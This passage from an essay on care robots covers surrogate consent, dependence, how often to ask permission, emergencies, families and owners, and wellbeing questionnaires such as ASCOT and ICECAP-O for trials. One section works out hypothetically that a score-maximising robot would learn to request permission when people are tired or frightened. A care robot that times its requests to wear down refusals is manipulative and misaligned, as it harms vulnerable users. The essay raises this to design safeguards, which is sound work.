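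*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that more than 90 percent of the situations involved treatment to save or sustain life. A daughter may know much better whether her father minds a reminder at breakfast than whether he would want a ventilator. The singer's daughter, who lives too far away to see the choir, might not know the singer's everyday preferences any better.

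The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps stand-ins predict a patient's wishes. According to *I Wish I Knew*, earlier conversations may do little except make stand-ins less likely to answer that they don't know. But in a small study of 60 pairs listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, stand-ins who had listened to the patient discuss his or her values with a researcher made better predictions than those who had not.

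Some relatives who decide for another person aren't trying to predict what that person would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogate decision-makers about algorithms that estimate what a patient would want. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. A robot that records a daughter's agreement as her father's consent may therefore be recording her opinion of what is good for him. It could at least record who gave permission, let the daughter's permission expire after a few months, and stop a non-urgent action when the father objects.

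### Agreement under dependence

People with full capacity also agree to things because they see no alternative. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) examine social robots under Canadian law and doubt that information alone can secure real consent. They cite an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a menial task. The researchers had told participants that they could quit at any time, but nearly half kept obeying the robot, even though they protested and many thought it was broken or mistaken. Some said they obeyed because they believed a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected.

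The participants could have walked out of the laboratory, but someone who needs a robot to get out of bed would find it harder to stop using it. Suppose a woman's robot lifts her every morning, and its terms of use let the company film the lift to improve its product. If she can refuse the filming only by giving up the lift, her signature is little evidence that she accepts being filmed. Berzuk and colleagues describe a similar position for parents whose child with autism needs a robot. The parents must take the company's terms or leave them, and may feel obliged to accept because their child needs the service.

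Asking for separate permissions helps here, provided that refusing one means losing only the benefits that depend on it. If the woman can refuse the filming and lose only what it would have brought her, her agreement to it is meaningful.

The law already limits how far some businesses can rely on a customer's choice. A bar profits from selling alcohol to people whose judgement gets worse as they buy more, so it has a legal duty to take steps to protect them. Berzuk and colleagues argue that companies should likewise answer for the risks they create when their robots' social behaviour lowers people's guard. This duty would apply regardless of what the customer had signed, which matters most for people who can't easily say no.

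### How often to ask, and when

A feeding robot makes hundreds of small movements during a meal, and Sarathy and colleagues accept that approving each one would be a burden. Standing permission can cover routine movements, so the robot asks only about something new. Some requests for permission are offensive in themselves. In one of their examples, a hospital cleaner may throw away a patient's empty food containers without asking, but shouldn't even ask to throw away the get-well cards.

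Robots also need to remember refusals accurately, because a robot that stored every refusal as "not yet" would keep asking people who had said no. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish a diner who says "not yet" when a waiter offers wine, which invites a later offer, from one who says no. Other answers attach a condition or withdraw an earlier yes.

Repetition alone can turn a refusal into a yes. Suppose a robot asks the singer every week whether it may send his daughter a report, and each time there is a 10 percent chance he says yes.

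chance of at least one yes in n requests = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that he has said yes at least once is 65 percent after ten weeks and 88 percent after 20. If a yes stands until he cancels it but a no lasts only until the next request, the robot will almost certainly get permission eventually. A fairer rule would also keep a no in force until he withdraws it.

Timing makes this worse. If he has a 40 percent chance of saying yes late in the evening, when he is tired, asking on two evenings works about as well as asking on ten mornings. The constrained formula doesn't prevent this. It forbids actions he hasn't permitted, but asking is permitted, and each yes adds options that may raise the health score. A robot that learns from that score would therefore have an incentive to ask when he is tired, frightened after a fall, or grateful for help. This is an inference from the formula, not an observation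 of any deployed robot, although the Oralytics toothbrush app did learn in which situations its prompts worked.

The remedy is to keep the timing of requests out of the robot's control. The singer could choose a fixed hour for them, and a yes given at any other time could take effect only after he confirms it the next morning. The maker could also check whether people cancel permissions given in the evening more often than those given after breakfast. The aim is for the robot to ask when a person is best able to refuse, which is roughly the reverse of what it would learn to do by itself.

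### Emergencies behind a closed door

If a man is unconscious on the floor, the robot can't ask whether it may call for help. Lawyers deal with such cases through presumed consent, which applies when someone knows a person hasn't agreed but reasonably believes the person would if asked. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a passer-by who pushes a child out of the way of a car and breaks the child's arm.

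It is harder to decide when a robot has good enough reason to think there is an emergency. In one of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, a patient tells a monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom when she bathes or uses the toilet. They suggest the robot could wait outside for her usual time plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the length of her visits varies, and then go in or alert a care worker.

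That threshold would produce a lot of intrusions. Suppose she goes five times a day for an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve. About 16 percent of visits would last longer than 14 minutes, so the robot would interrupt her five or six times a week with nothing wrong. If it waited 18 minutes, it would do so about once every nine days, and if it waited 22 minutes, about once in five months. But waiting 22 minutes instead of 14 could also leave her on the floor eight minutes longer after a real fall. Very long visits are probably more common than the bell curve implies, so there would be more false alarms than these estimates suggest.

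Calling through the door intrudes on her much less than coming in. She could also decide beforehand by telling the robot, "If I've been in there for 18 minutes and don't answer you, fetch my neighbour." The robot then doesn't have to presume her consent, because she has given permission and set the conditions.

An emergency exception can also undo the limit it belongs to. If the robot may override a person's refusal whenever it predicts enough harm, her refusal is again being weighed against the health score, and anyone who gives that score more weight makes her refusal easier to override. It is safer to limit the exception to events she has been told about in advance, such as silence after two calls, and to allow only certain responses, such as fetching someone.

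### Families and carers

Relatives and carers bear some of the consequences of what a person permits. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups that discussed Sorell and Draper's framework in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were older people aged 62 to 95, professional carers, and relatives or friends who provide care.

One story concerned Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. She likes her robot's reminders about antibiotics but not its reminders to raise her leg, and she isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. The question was whether the robot should tell the nurse. Surprisingly, the older people were the most willing to have a robot pass health information to professionals. One said there was no point in having the robot if it didn't, though others in those groups called such monitoring unethical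 or "Big Brother-ish". A British professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot contradict her in front of the nurse. Some professionals realised that the robot could also report on them.

Jenkins and Draper recommend that everyone negotiate the terms of the robot's use in advance, and suggest that older people could decide what happens to their information and revisit the decision at intervals. If Marie has agreed that the robot will record her movements for the nurse, she knows what she can keep to herself. Otherwise, she might take it for a companion without knowing that it is informing on her.

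In the other, harder story, Louis, who is 75, plays online poker through his robot and doesn't let it tell his family when he falls. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to give him extra care. The family wants to reprogram the robot to report his falls and block the poker. Some professionals suspected that relatives in this position might be protecting their inheritance. Some of the older people were more sympathetic to the family, because the children have to "pick up the pieces". Many participants also thought Louis's sons, not his daughters-in-law, should deal with him, even though the women share in the care.

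Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests should sometimes take precedence, for instance when gambling for fun could leave relatives with debts. But a carer's strongest claim is over her own time. A Dutch professional in the study said that the family can't force Louis, but can tell him that they will no longer be able to look after him. Louis then keeps control of the robot's settings, and his family has a fair say over what they do themselves. This also puts pressure on Louis, who needs his daughters-in-law and may accept the alerts only so that they keep coming to help. Nobody can remove that pressure entirely, but it is better for him to know that their help depends on the alerts than to discover that someone has changed the settings.

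Most participants came from the project's own volunteer panels, and they discussed written stories, so the study is better evidence of what people disagree about than of how many take each side.

### Owners and payers

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked whether it matters who owns a care robot, and published the results on Robohub in *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, asks her care robot for a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, who is 42, severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke, asks for junk food.

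The poll drew 325 responses. More than three quarters said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owns it, but fewer than half said so if someone else does. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient who owns the robot changed to "never" when someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

The published account gives no ages, countries or method of recruitment, and people who answer a poll on robot ethics are unlikely to be typical. Both cases involve serious illness, so we can learn little from them about a healthy woman who wants a glass of sherry. Still, the poll suggests that people's intuitions favour ownership more strongly than their considered views do.

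Ownership is a poor basis for deciding how much say a patient has. The drink would do Emma the same harm whether she bought the robot or a hospital lent it to her. If owners' wishes prevailed, people who could afford a robot would decide for themselves whether to drink, while those who received one from a city or a public insurer would not. An owner can reasonably forbid damage to the machine or ask for it back, but neither requires authority over what Emma drinks.

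Consent limits what the robot may do to her, but it doesn't establish that the robot must do what she asks. A robot could respect all her refusals and still decline to pour. But she can't reach the bottle herself, so declining determines whether she drinks, and a maker can't treat it as neutral. One respondent proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together, which is close to what Jenkins and Draper recommend.

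Payers want to know whether the robot is worth the money. A public insurer can usually learn that from totals for many users, without seeing what any one person told the robot. If it wants individual records, it should have to ask each user, and a discount for agreeing would put the most pressure on those who can least afford to refuse.

### What Frank cannot permit

A user's consent to monitoring doesn't cover other people. In another of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, a monitoring robot follows a resident into the bedroom of a bedridden neighbour. The neighbour has not agreed to the camera, though the resident may have. The robot could wait outside for as long as such visits usually last and then check on the resident or call a care worker, but every unnecessary call takes staff away from someone else.

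Frank, the thief in *Robot & Frank*, permits every burglary, so a robot limited to actions he permits would still help him rob the library and the developer. The formula therefore needs a second condition:

choose the action a with the highest H(a), where a must belong to both P(t) and L

L is the set of actions that respect the law and other people's rights, and Frank can't add anything to it. Requiring consent from everyone affected instead would be unworkable, because the robot would need the neighbours' permission every time it took Frank for a walk. Most of the limits therefore have to come from general rules, and the people who write them have to decide which effects on others count. For example, they could easily justify a ban on theft, but not a rule that protected the developer from all annoyance.

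Control over data raises the same problem. When Frank agrees to erase the robot's memory, he is deciding what happens to a record of his own life, but he is also destroying evidence that the people he robbed could have used. If the maker had promised users control over their data, Frank would be allowed to delete it unless the maker had written an exception. That exception would have to be narrow, because a robot has to monitor its owner to keep evidence against him.

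## Judging a care robot by more than one outcome

A robot can do only what the singer has permitted and still leave him worse off. He might agree to each reminder because each one seems trivial, and notice a year later that he no longer goes to the choir. To find out whether this happens, somebody has to measure the parts of his life that the robot's objective omits. Social care researchers have developed questionnaires that measure much of this, and robot makers could use them.

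### ASCOT and ICECAP-O

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a British set of questionnaires for people who receive care at home or in a care home. *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit SCT4 (ASCOT-SCT4) Guidance* (Towers, Towers and colleagues, 2026) explains the version that people fill in themselves. This version covers eight domains: control over daily life, personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, personal safety, social participation, occupation (how people spend their time), a clean and comfortable home, and dignity. In each domain, the person picks one of four weighted statements.

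score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

A score of 1 means the best answer in every domain. A score of 0 represents a state that members of the public considered no better than being dead, and the lowest possible score is −0.17.

Suppose the singer answers before the robot arrives and again after six months of insistent reminders. By then he feels safer but has left the choir.

| Domain | Before | After six months |
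|---|---|---|
| Control over daily life | As much as he wants (1.000) | Some, but not enough (0.541) |
| Personal safety | Adequate, but less than he would like (0.452) | As safe as he wants (0.880) |
| Social participation | As much contact as he wants (0.873) | Some, but not enough (0.497) |
| Occupation | Spends his time as he wants (0.962) | Does some things he enjoys, but not enough (0.567) |
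| Other four, second-best answer in each | 2.981 | 2.981 |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The questionnaire detects the loss of the choir, which its writers had never heard of, because its statements about occupation refer to "things I value or enjoy" and he decides what those are.

But the total can hide a loss. If only his control and his safety had changed, the gain of 0.428 for safety would have almost cancelled the loss of 0.459 for control, and his score would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.80. A buyer who saw only the total would conclude that the robot had hardly affected him. So anyone using ASCOT to look for harm needs the answers for each domain.

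ICECAP-O is a shorter questionnaire for people aged 65 and over. It has five attributes, and health is not one of them. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* lists the value of every answer, and its table gives these best and worst values:

| Attribute | Best answer | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | All the love and friendship I want | 0.2535 | −0.0128 |
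| Security | No concern about the future | 0.1788 | 0.0321 |
| Role | Able to do everything that makes me feel valued | 0.1923 | 0.0151 |
| Enjoyment | All the enjoyment and pleasure I want | 0.1660 | 0.0168 |
| Control | Able to be completely independent | 0.2094 | −0.0512 |

The score is the sum of the five values. If the singer starts with the best answer for enjoyment and the second-best for the other four, he scores 0.87. If leaving the choir moves him to the third-best answer for attachment, role and enjoyment, his score falls to 0.67.

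ASCOT's question about control is better than ICECAP-O's for judging this robot. In ASCOT, control means choosing what to do and when, which the eight o'clock reminders take away from him. In ICECAP-O, it means independence, and he might well say that a robot that manages his tablets makes him more independent.

### What a person is able to do and be

ICECAP-O draws on the capabilities approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. This approach judges how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and be, rather than by her income or how satisfied she feels. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could eat. ICECAP-O's developers came to this approach through interviews with older people, who said that losing the ability to pursue the things they cared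 about limited their lives. The questionnaire's answers therefore begin with phrases such as "I can have" and "I am able to".

Counting outings would therefore sometimes mislead. A man who stays at home because he prefers to has lost nothing, while a man whose family sends him to a day centre he hates goes out more often and is no better off. But questions about ability can mislead too, because people adapt. Someone who gave up going out years ago may sincerely answer that he can do everything he wants. A falling count of outings would show that something had changed, so a trial should use both measures.

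The same device can give one person more options and another fewer. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) analyses interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. One man, whose wife had been there to call for help when he fell onto a bedside table, saw the point of an alarm button for times when he was alone. A woman in her nineties accepted that she might fall and was content to do nothing more about it. A nursing home carer described residents who dislike the pressure mat beside their bed and avoid it with "very acrobatic" manoeuvres to get out at the foot of the bed. The mat then does not record that the resident got up, even though the resident is taking a bigger risk than before.

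Tian and colleagues use the capabilities approach to argue for care arrangements in which the carer's values match the older person's. Their interviews also give trial designers a reason to look beyond average results, since a device that helps half its users and harms the other half could appear to have no effect.

Rehabilitation clinicians use a more personal tool called goal attainment scaling. The patient and a clinician choose a goal together and describe five possible results, from −2 to +2, with 0 as the expected one. For the singer, 0 might be singing at both weekly rehearsals as he does now, −1 missing one of them most weeks, and −2 leaving the choir. Going to the pub with the others afterwards could be +1, and joining the summer tour +2. This scale reflects what he cares about more closely than a general questionnaire would. But a score of 0 means something different for each person,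 and a maker who helped to write the goals could steer people towards easy ones. Someone independent should record the goals with the patient before anyone knows who will get a robot.

### A trial of the diuretic robot

When US hospitals set out to reduce falls in 2008, they had no balancing measure, such as time spent walking, to show what patients lost as a result. A designer can choose a balancing measure for a robot by asking what the robot would displace if it pursued its target too hard. A robot that gets more people to take a diuretic at eight could leave them with fewer outings and less company, and pressing them to take it could reduce their control over their day.

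A hypothetical trial has 100 participants over 65 who live at home, take a diuretic every morning and can consent. Everyone gets a pill box that records when it opens, and a random half also get the robot. The trial lasts six months, after a month of measurements without any robot. That first month matters because health workers told Higgins and colleagues that they see only a "snapshot" of a patient, often just after a crisis. The organizers publish the following rules before the trial starts.

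| Measure | How they collect it | When the robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence (main result) | Pill box: share of doses taken within the hours the person's doctor accepts | No clear rise compared with the group without robots |
| Outings | Weekly phone call: times the person went out for something they had chosen | The 95 percent confidence interval includes a loss of one outing a week |
| Company | Same call: hours spent with friends, family and neighbours | The interval includes a loss of three hours a week |
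| Control over daily life | ASCOT question at the start, after three months and at the end | More than five of the 50 people with robots fall from the top two answers to the bottom two, and an independent interviewer finds that the robot contributed |

Defining adherence by the times a doctor accepts already removes part of the problem. If the singer's doctor accepts any time before two in the afternoon, a tablet at noon on choir days counts as on time, and moving it would not improve the robot's adherence score.

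The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small a loss it has to rule out:

people per group ≈ 21 × (1 − r²) × (spread ÷ limit)²

The spread is the standard deviation between people, and r is the correlation between a person's first and last measurements. The factor 21 gives a harmless robot a 90 percent chance of passing on one measure, and so at least an 80 percent chance of passing on both outings and company. If the spread is two outings a week, the limit is one outing and r is 0.7, the trial needs 43 people per group. The number for company is the same if the spread is six hours. Fifty per group allows for a few dropouts. A limit of half an outing would raise the number to about 170 per group.

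The limit is a loss of one outing a week, but with 43 people per group the robot passes only if the loss measured in the trial is below about 0.4 outings. Even so, a small average loss can include serious harm to a minority. If the robot made one user in five give up two outings a week, the average would fall by only 0.4. The rule for control therefore uses the number of people who lose control, not an average. A robot that took control away from one user in five would fail this rule 95 percent of the time, and one that took it away from one user in 20 would pass 96 percent of the time.

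The robot fails if it breaks any of these limits, however much adherence improves. Without this rule, a maker who saw adherence rise by 15 points and outings fall by one a week would find reasons to justify the exchange. Such an exchange is sometimes justified, and for insulin the doctors and patients who plan a trial could reasonably accept a larger loss, but they would have to say so before they saw the results. People who send the robot back should still answer the calls and questionnaires.

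### Care values in the design

By the time a care robot reaches a trial, the maker has built it and spent most of the money. With *value sensitive design*, engineers consider people's values earlier, while they can still change the product. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted this method for care robots by adding four values from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and attention to how the person responds. In the six steps of her care-centred version, designers describe a care activity as it is without a robot, work out which values it serves, describe the robot, analyse the activity with the robot in it, compare the two versions, and recommend changes.

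In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) analyse the lifting of a patient. Its external goal is to get her safely from the bed into the wheelchair. But she is also vulnerable while being lifted and learns whether she can trust the nurse, and that trust later affects whether she is honest about her symptoms and takes her medicine. The paper concludes that a robot may take over the part of an activity that serves an external goal, provided it doesn't take over the part that is valuable in itself. A robot could therefore increase safe transfers but make patients less likely to take their medicine months later, because they never formed a relationship with the nurse.

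The method has rarely reached engineers. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) tried it at the Dutch robotics company Heemskerk Innovative Technology, on software that steers a wheeled Tiago robot through corridors. Nothing in interviews with 19 people, mostly engineers and caregivers, suggested that the engineers were indifferent to patients. One engineer explained that a patient's experience is hard to take into account because it is harder to measure than the weight a robot can lift.

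One of the three barriers Landuyt met was that engineers and caregivers used the same words for different things. To the engineers, "reciprocity" meant that the robot acknowledges a command, for instance with a click or a light, while to the caregivers it meant a relationship in which both sides adapt.

The second barrier was that the six steps go straight from describing the robot to evaluating it, with no guidance for the months of programming in between. Engineers filled that gap with existing software, whose default aim is to reach the destination efficiently. This software already contained some value judgements. In one program that Landuyt adapted, keeping to a course that people can understand had a weight of 11 and progress towards the goal a weight of 2. Both numbers were in the middle of the code, where no setting could change them and a nurse had no chance to object to them. Landuyt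 reads the weights as valuing politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, which goes too far because the effect of a weight also depends on the usual size of the quantity it multiplies.

The third barrier appeared when 20 people compared two versions of the robot. One used standard navigation software, which keeps to its line and reacts late. The other signalled early which side it would pass on and gave way. Hospital staff mostly preferred the standard version because it was predictable, and some found the other erratic. In the care home, people preferred the version that gave way, and thought the standard robot was unresponsive to residents when it stopped and waited. In an emergency scenario, nearly everyone chose the version that gave way.

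Measurements of the robot's movement could not have settled this. The version that gave way moved far more smoothly, yet hospital staff chose the jerkier one, which also frequently came within 45 centimetres of people, a distance researchers treat as intimate. Landuyt recommends separate settings for hospitals and care homes, although the thesis is inconsistent about which needs the wider safety margin. Most of the 20 participants were staff and at most two spoke for users, so the preferences are largely those of people who work around the robot rather than the people it is meant to help.

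### A yogurt with Nyam

Feeding seems to have a plain external goal, and a robot can easily record how well it meets that goal. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a robot arm called Nyam at a Barcelona hospital specialising in geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients with severe mobility problems each used it to eat a snack on five days. The robot logged how long each snack took, the number and pace of the spoonfuls, and how often the patient's attention wandered. Three patients started each spoonful with a button, three by looking at the robot, and three used a version that also talked. The snacks went much the same with all three versions, and nobody choked or fell ill.

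The patients had very little autonomy in the usual sense of deciding for themselves. They could not choose their snack, and the first patients got fat-free yogurt because custard ran off the spoon. An engineer needed about 20 minutes each day to adjust the arm, and once or twice needed as many as 45, sometimes with more than seven people in a small shared room. Eating half to three quarters of a yogurt then took at least ten minutes. Yet the patients were cheerful, and in interviews they rated the experience very positively for their autonomy and well-being.

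Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this with the idea of *relational autonomy*. Someone who can't lift a half-full bottle of water depends on a network of people and equipment for everything he does, and he is freer when he can trust that network. One 74-year-old man said that when somebody feeds him, what matters to him is that the person is comfortable. On this view, the robot helped because it fitted in with the people around the bed.

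A simpler explanation is that the robot brought visitors. One patient who usually spent the day alone had a hospital director drop in to say hello. The study had no comparison group, and two of its three authors are roboticists from the team that designed the experiment. Both explanations raise the same worry that, in ordinary use, a busy assistant might start the robot and leave. The patient would then eat alone, but the log of spoonfuls would look as good as before. A trial of a feeding robot should therefore record who is with the patient at meals and for how long.

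### Standards and law

The main international safety standard is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. According to its summary, these robots perform tasks to improve their users' quality of life, but the requirements concern safe design, protective measures and information for users. In June 2026 this edition was still current, and its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft excludes medical applications and adds material on physical contact between people and robots.

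A newer IEC standard, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), deals with how well home robots work. It applies to robots for "active assisted living" that monitor people or help them communicate, move about and carry out daily activities. Its criteria include audio and video quality, the range of activities a robot supports and the contents of test reports. It does not cover safety or medical use. A robot could meet both organisations' standards without anyone finding out whether its users go out less, and a medication robot might count as medical and fall outside the IEC's.

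European law covers some of the worst cases. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A robot that frightened a confused woman into obeying it could fall under that ban. The singer's robot probably would not, since a court may not regard the loss of a choir as significant harm. If a maker intends its robot for a medical purpose, EU medical device rules require clinical evidence that it achieves that purpose and that its benefits outweigh its risks. But the maker states the purpose, and if that purpose is adherence, the rules do not specifically require anyone to track how often the person goes out.

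### Objections to longer lists

A longer list of measures is still a proxy, and the theorem on incomplete objectives applies to a robot that pursues eight attributes as well as to one that pursues a single attribute, as long as something is missing. This is a good reason to keep balancing measures out of the robot's objective and use them only to judge it. If the singer's robot earned points for outings, it might nag him to leave the house. Makers can still adapt their next model to the measures they expect in a trial, so interviewers should add an open question, such as "What have you stopped doing since the robot came?"

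Someone also has to choose the weights. ASCOT's come from the preferences of 1,000 members of the public. Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of social care for adults*, found no substantive differences between the public's preferences and those of people who use care services, and control over daily life was the key domain for both. That supports the weights as an average, but the singer may value his mornings far more than the average person does. Setting a separate limit for each measure avoids adding everything up but still requires judgement, because a limit of one outing a week is also a decision about what adherence is worth. People who take diuretics should have the largest say in that decision, since they would lose the outings. An insurer comparing a robot with an extra hour of home help, however, needs a single number, and can reasonably use the public's weights if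 it also publishes the results for each domain.

Questionnaires tire frail people, and some can't answer them. ASCOT has nine questions, including one on dignity that doesn't count towards the score, and ICECAP-O has five. ASCOT also has an easy-read version for people with mild to moderate dementia, described in PSSRU's *ASCOT SCT4 ER OP guidance* (2024), and a version that someone else answers on the person's behalf. *Reliability of the ICECAP-O Quality of Life Scale* reports a test in which 54 people with dementia who lived at home answered twice. The correlation between their two scores was 0.56 with the standard weights and 0.68 without them, which is good enough to compare groups but not to show whether one person is worse off. An ASCOT score requires an answer to all eight scored questions, so the frailest people are the most likely to be missing from the results. Observation can replace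 some of the questions for them. In Barcelona, many patients were too weak to talk for long, so the researchers relied mainly on watching them eat.

Money is a harder problem, because a small company can't easily pay for a six-month trial with 100 people. It could start with the interview version of ASCOT, in which people rate their lives as they are and as they would expect them to be without the service (University of Kent's *ASCOT INT4 Guidance v2.1* (2026) explains the ratings). The difference between the two ratings gives an estimate of the service's effect without a comparison group. People may guess wrongly about life without the robot, but if several customers had stopped going out, 20 such interviews would probably reveal it. The amount of testing should also depend on what the robot can do, since a robot that learns which arguments make people give in needs a trial much more than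 a box that chimes once at eight, which hardly needs one.

Public buyers could pay for much of the testing, since they need the results too. A city considering four medication robots could test them against one shared comparison group. With 50 people in each group, this would take 250 participants instead of the 400 needed for four separate trials.
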